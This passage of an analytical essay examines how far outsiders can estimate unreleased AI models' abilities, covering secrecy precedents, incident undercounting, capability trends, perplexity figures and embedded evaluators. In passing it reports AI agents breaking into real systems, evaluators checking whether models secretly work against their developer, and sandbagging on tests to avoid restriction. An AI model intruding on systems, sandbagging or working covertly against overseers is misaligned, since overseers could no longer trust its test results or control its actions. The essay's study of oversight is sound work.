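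Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in an IBM journal in 1994 why IBM had kept its design criteria secret after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The method worked against many other ciphers, so publishing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Secret work acknowledged | Years before others published | Years before acknowledgement |
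|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | 6 | 27 |
| Cocks's method | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 4 | 24 |
| Williamson's method | 1974 | 1976 | 1997 | 2 | 23 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 16 | 20 |

The organisations hid for 20 years or more that they had made these discoveries, but others made the same discoveries much sooner than that. GCHQ was two to six years ahead of the public.

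Critics in the 1970s knew that IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain parts of the cipher's design, but had no way to work out what the designers were hiding. Many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. The unexplained parts in fact made the cipher stronger against an attack the critics had never heard of.

### Could an AI company keep a secret for 20 years?

GCHQ's staff risked prison if they talked. AI companies mostly rely on confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal or lawsuits, which didn't stop the people who spoke to Axios. When a company does classified work, though, its staff face much the same penalties as Ellis and his colleagues did.

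Ellis, Cocks and Williamson had also chosen careers in which they couldn't expect public credit, whereas many AI researchers want it. AI researchers also often move to rival companies, taking with them at least a general idea of what is possible.

Competition makes it less likely that one company will be the only one with a discovery for long. Few academics worked seriously on cryptography in the early 1970s, yet they caught up with GCHQ within a few years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now train similar models at the same time, often for the same problems. If one company's model can make a discovery, a competitor's model can probably make it before long. But the competitor might also keep it secret, and the public still wouldn't know.

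Other conditions make secrecy easier. Neither GCHQ's methods nor IBM's attack harmed anyone who could complain, and the same is true of a theorem, a drug candidate or a cheaper way to train models. IBM could also use its secret to build a stronger cipher without revealing it, and an AI company could likewise benefit from a better training method while keeping it secret.

AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a result. Jarred Sumner's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis used about 60 copies of Claude and one employee. When one person can do a project that once required a team, a company can keep the result secret more easily because fewer people could leak it. But the agents leave detailed logs, which other staff may read later, as happened with the Medicare breach.

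Governments could also ask for silence, as the NSA's advice to IBM shows. A company whose model found a way to break a widely used cipher would have good safety reasons to agree, at least until people had replaced the cipher. Such a secret could probably last for years. An ordinary scientific result seems much less likely to stay secret that long, because the company would gain little by hiding it and its staff would want credit.

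### The secrets that nobody has counted

The table can include only secrets that have come out. The incidents of 2026 took three or four months to come to light, but they don't show how long AI companies' secrets usually last.

The delays would look short even if most incidents took years to come out, because only those already public can be counted. An incident from May that was public by early December took at most about seven months to come out. Suppose that 100 incidents happened in May, of which ten came out after three months, 40 will come out after five years and 50 never will. Someone counting in December would find ten incidents with an average delay of three months, the same result as if only ten had happened and all had come out after three months.

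Epidemiologists had this problem early in the AIDS epidemic. They wanted to know how long people carried the virus before falling ill, but at first they could count only those who had already fallen ill, so their average was too short. They could correct for this partly because they could estimate when people had become infected, but nobody outside the AI companies has a list of when their models did something worth reporting.

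The known cases also differ from the unknown ones, because an incident is easier to discover if it damages an alert company, leaves messages on a public website or upsets an employee. Hugging Face had security staff and its own AI tools monitoring its network. If an AI agent broke into a small firm with neither, the agent's developer might be the only one able to report it.

The companies' reviews reduce this problem but don't remove it. OpenAI said it had searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Sam Altman described the records as petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, of logs. Its staff have to decide what to search for and which findings are serious enough to report, so outsiders see only the findings they select.

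Two independent searches would allow a rough estimate of the total number of incidents. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many fish in the next catch are marked. Suppose a company listed 60 incidents that left traces on public websites, and outside researchers, without seeing the list, found 40, of which 12 were on it. The researchers would have found one in five of the company's incidents. If they had also found one in five of all such incidents, the total would be about 200. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 would be on neither.

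The estimate would probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the searches look more thorough than they are. It would also leave out anything that outsiders had no chance of finding, such as a proof, a molecule or a training method that has never left a company's computers.

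## How far can outsiders estimate what unreleased models can do?

Leaks and log searches reveal what a model did, often months afterwards. Outsiders can also try to estimate what unreleased models can do now. They can extrapolate the trend in released models' scores, study the figures developers publish about their internal models, or rely on assessors to whom a developer has given access.

### Trend and lag

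The simplest estimate combines how fast the best models improve with how long companies keep them before release. Epoch AI tracks improvement with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Progress sped up in April 2024, and the best score has since risen by about 14 to 15 points a year.

At that rate, a model its developer has held back for four months would score about 5 points above the best public model. This is slightly less than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3 on its release in April 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (167 in September). A gap of that size can matter a good deal, since OpenAI graded its models before Astra as High in computer security and Astra as Critical.

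Single scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, more than twice the width of the 5-point gap. Like the intervals for other recent models, it extends further above the score than below it, so the models probably share much of the error. The difference between two models' scores may therefore be more reliable than either score.

The lag is harder to pin down than the rate, because companies rarely say when their staff began using a model. A few cases give some idea. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, got its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023. (These models work through a problem in writing before they answer.) OpenAI also spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating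 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, it learned of three recent models that the company had finished training but not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Model or method | Earliest documented internal date | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Reasoning models | Mid-2023 | September 2024 (o1-preview) | About 14 months |
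| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 (announced) | 16 April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (early version) | 3 May 2026 (port of Bun) | 9 June 2026 | 5 weeks |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Mid-October 2026 (Linux search) | 5 November 2026 (unveiled) | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 (end of training) | Not released by 5 November | Over 3 months so far |

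Most of these intervals are minimums, because staff had probably used the models before the first documented date. The longest interval is for a new method that OpenAI still had to develop into a product. At 15 points a year, three weeks of progress is about 1 point and six months is about 7.5, so the estimate depends heavily on which interval an outsider treats as typical.

Even on the day Anthropic releases a model, its staff may already be working with the successor. The company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

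Extending a trend also assumes that the next model will follow it, and Claude Mythos Preview did not. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. The analysis *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, which reads these scores off a graph, estimates that a gain of this size had previously taken Anthropic about six months. An outsider who extended the old trend from Opus 4.6 would have put the new model more than 5 points too low.

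It is also unclear which trend to extend after such a jump. Anthropic calculated that its growth rate was 28.8 points a year if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, but 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. Four months of growth would then add about 10 or 22 points instead of 5. The higher figure relies almost entirely on one model, so it is a poor guide to the next model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough check because METR could include the scores of unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR attributed its higher figure to adding newer, unreleased models. The unreleased models therefore seem to score somewhat above the trend for released ones.

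In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concludes from this result that Mythos Preview was not a single jump in otherwise steady progress. He writes that one could argue it was by looking only at public models, but that the internal models rule this out. His conclusion seems too confident, since 1.7 is well within METR's range. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

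### From a score to an accomplishment

An index averages many abilities, and a single ability can change much more abruptly than the average. *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) sorts 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, by how performance changed as models grew. Performance improved smoothly on 29% of the tasks. On another 33%, small models did badly, but performance rose sharply once models reached a certain size. On the rest, performance stayed flat, declined or followed no clear pattern.

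In one example, Wei asked models of different sizes to translate "I like to play soccer and tennis" into Spanish. The two smallest repeated the English, and the next one up translated it. Someone who knew only the average scores could have predicted that the larger model would be better, but not that it would start to translate.

These tasks are easy by current standards, but the problem remains. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have nearly equal scores on Epoch's index, 161.0 and 161.3. Nobody could have inferred from those scores that an early version of Fable 5 had translated half a million lines of Bun. The translation also depended on an experienced engineer and a large set of tests. A trend can suggest that a company's internal model is several months ahead of the public ones, but it can't show that anyone has used the model to find a drug.

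### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Outsiders can make better estimates if a developer publishes measurements of its internal models. Pachocki published such measurements in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that this was the first time the company had done so.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which further training turns into a chatbot or an agent. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text it was not trained on.

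To calculate it, the tester takes a passage of *N* tokens and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.80. The perplexity is *e* to the power of 0.80, or about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0.

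Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI runs this test on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table gives Pachocki's figures, and the third column converts them to the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
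|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model behind the mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

An increase of ten percentage points separates the first ChatGPT from a model that solved problems mathematicians had worked on for decades. Pachocki expects another transformation when models reach 0.68 to 0.70. He writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and that "we may not be testing for them today".

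The published graph also includes models that the public can't use. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The graph is direct evidence from OpenAI that the company has a better base model than the one behind GPT-6.2, whereas benchmark scores for public models could only have provided indirect evidence.

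Perplexity is a good guide to what an internal model can do only if ability depends mainly on pretraining, and for a long period on the graph it didn't. OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the company taught its models to reason during that time, which greatly improved them at mathematics and programming. An outsider who watched only perplexity would have missed this progress. Pachocki lists this among the measure's limits.

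He also concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from a few earlier jumps, so it shows more clearly that he expects something important than what that will be. Zvi doubts that the lower score caused the leap in mathematics, because OpenAI was improving many other things at the same time.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because even a perfect model would fail to predict some text, and how much is unknown. If the lowest possible score for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.68 would have removed half of its avoidable error, although its score fell by only about a tenth. If it were 0.20, the same improvement would have removed only a seventh of the avoidable error.

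Comparisons between companies are even harder, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole line add up to 2.4 for both. If one model divides the line into four tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.6. If the other divides it into three, its log-perplexity is 0.8, so it looks worse although it isn't. OpenAI also changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this.

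Microsoft could fairly compare its model with OpenAI's because it has access to OpenAI's test sample and divides text the same way. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic hasn't published equivalent figures. Zvi suggests it may be unable to do so before 14 December because securities law restricts what a company can say soon after listing its shares.

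### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An outsider with access to a company's models and records needs to extrapolate less. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Each company could decide which of its private information METR published.

METR later spent 11 weeks working with internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the risk report the company had published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public report couldn't have discovered this without that access.

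Embedded evaluators are meant to make such access more regular. In September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
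| METR | Bad behaviour by models during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for bad behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

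ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the evaluators may receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo has explained its terms in the most detail, and Zvi reprints them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

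Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that it is true. Apollo could not, for example, report a dangerous result on an engineer's word alone. But if OpenAI refused to attest to something, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. Readers would then learn more from OpenAI's silence, because they would know that Apollo had asked.

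Critics say these terms fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the agents' messages on the German wiki, said that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

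Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. He may resent the company, but he knows better than most how it treats evaluators. The dismissals could make other employees more cautious about what they tell Apollo.

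Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often veto individual members of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, when METR wrote that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, and the evaluators will probably learn things that outsiders otherwise couldn't. But unlike normal employees, they can't read Slack or talk freely to most of the staff, so the critics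 are right that this isn't the access Altman described.

The evaluators will also spend little time looking for hidden accomplishments. They are studying whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. None of the four is assigned to find out what the unreleased models have achieved in chemistry or computer security. Apollo might come across such a result in the records, but its reports could be thorough and accurate without mentioning it.

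Even with broader access, evaluators couldn't read everything. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its members, wrote that the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Abilities that the developer has not found

Even an evaluator who could read every file at OpenAI would learn only what its staff had tried. A developer trains a language model on a large amount of data, rather than designing its abilities one by one, and then has to find out what the model can do.

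For example, Pachocki says that GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which encouraged OpenAI to develop that ability by further training. The first of the resulting reasoning models appeared 18 months after GPT-4. During that time, millions of people used GPT-4 without seeing how much better such training could make a model.

Repeated failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability unless the number of attempts is very large. Suppose a model would solve a problem in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The chance that it fails every time drops to 5% only after about 300 attempts. Few companies would pay for 300 long attempts at a problem they expected the model to fail.

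Undiscovered abilities are probably most common where testing is slow. OpenAI could give its model about 4,000 mathematical problems because each attempt took a few hours of computing and Lean could check many of the answers. No company seems to have described a search of that size in materials science, where somebody has to make and measure each material. A model may already have suggested an excellent battery material in a conversation, and nobody followed up on it.

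A model might also hide an ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example because a high score would lead the developer to restrict the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the risks for which the company was still developing tests. Pachocki now expects models to become more aware of being tested, which would make low scores harder to trust.

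A company can therefore honestly say that it knows of no dangerous ability in a model that has one. Stronger laws and better access for evaluators would not solve this, because they can only reveal what somebody already knows. Finding unknown abilities requires more elicitation, preferably by people whose expertise differs from that of the developer's staff. Internal models get much less elicitation than released ones, so a company may know less about its strongest model than about its older ones.

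### The case for a large gap

People who think companies are hiding a great deal point first to the staff who told Axios that their companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. They also cite the incidents in which agents broke into real systems, and results from unreleased models, such as the Riemann proof. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, adds that AI companies run their models with vastly more computing power than ordinary users do.

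Companies also have reasons to keep their best models to themselves. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, and asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal and 4 expected companies to release them. The other 6 gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

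The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power, since a company can't use the same chips for its customers and its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned the risk that others would misuse or copy the model.

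These interviews are useful for the arguments they contain, but they are weak evidence of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers also used Claude to sort the answers into categories, and it may have misread some of the less definite ones.

### The case for a small gap

People who expect a small gap between released and unreleased models first point to financial pressure. Training is extremely expensive, and a company earns nothing from customers on a model it doesn't sell. In ten interviews, researchers gave this pressure as a reason to expect release. A start-up founder argued that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, since the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue.

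Interviewees also mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting in the industry. In seven interviews, they suggested that governments might intervene if a company tried to keep such a powerful model to itself. One interviewee thought the FBI would raid the company.

Rival companies' models are also close in capability. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release, but no model since then has led for much more than three months. If a company held back its best model for a year, a competitor would therefore probably release one as good. Microsoft's perplexity score supports this, because it shows that a company seldom counted among the leaders has a base model similar to the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

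### Weighing the two cases

The staff accounts, METR's findings and OpenAI's perplexity graph make it very likely that unreleased models are more capable than public ones. The incidents are weaker evidence of the size of this gap, because a public model might have been able to break into the same systems. The mathematical results are the best evidence that the gap can matter, although the Riemann proof also depended on an exceptional mathematician.

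Commercial pressure is a good reason to doubt that companies hold many models back for years, but a weaker reason to expect them to sell their best model. One interviewee described how a company could keep a large model internal and use it to train a smaller, cheaper one for customers. The company would then earn money from the large model without letting rivals copy it directly.

Companies also seldom boast about dangerous abilities, and a leak may reveal little about what a model has done. Competition between companies is similarly limited as evidence of what they have not released. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all delayed releasing their models by six months, the leader on Epoch's index would still change often, and outsiders would see no sign of the delay.

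The two sides disagree less than they seem to if one is measuring the lag in months and the other is considering its consequences. The documented cases make a lag of three to six months plausible for a leading model. That amounts to 4 to 8 points at 15 points a year, or 7 to 14 if progress is now 1.9 times as fast. The lag is short by the standards of most industries, but in that time an internal model could acquire an important ability that no public model has.

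The lag may also be getting longer. When Field and colleagues did their interviews, the main argument for expecting a small gap was that companies had too much to lose by waiting. Since then, OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that it says could slow its releases, and Anthropic has said that it may hold models back even if doing so hurts the company. If companies delay releases for safety but keep training new models at the same pace, the gap will grow.
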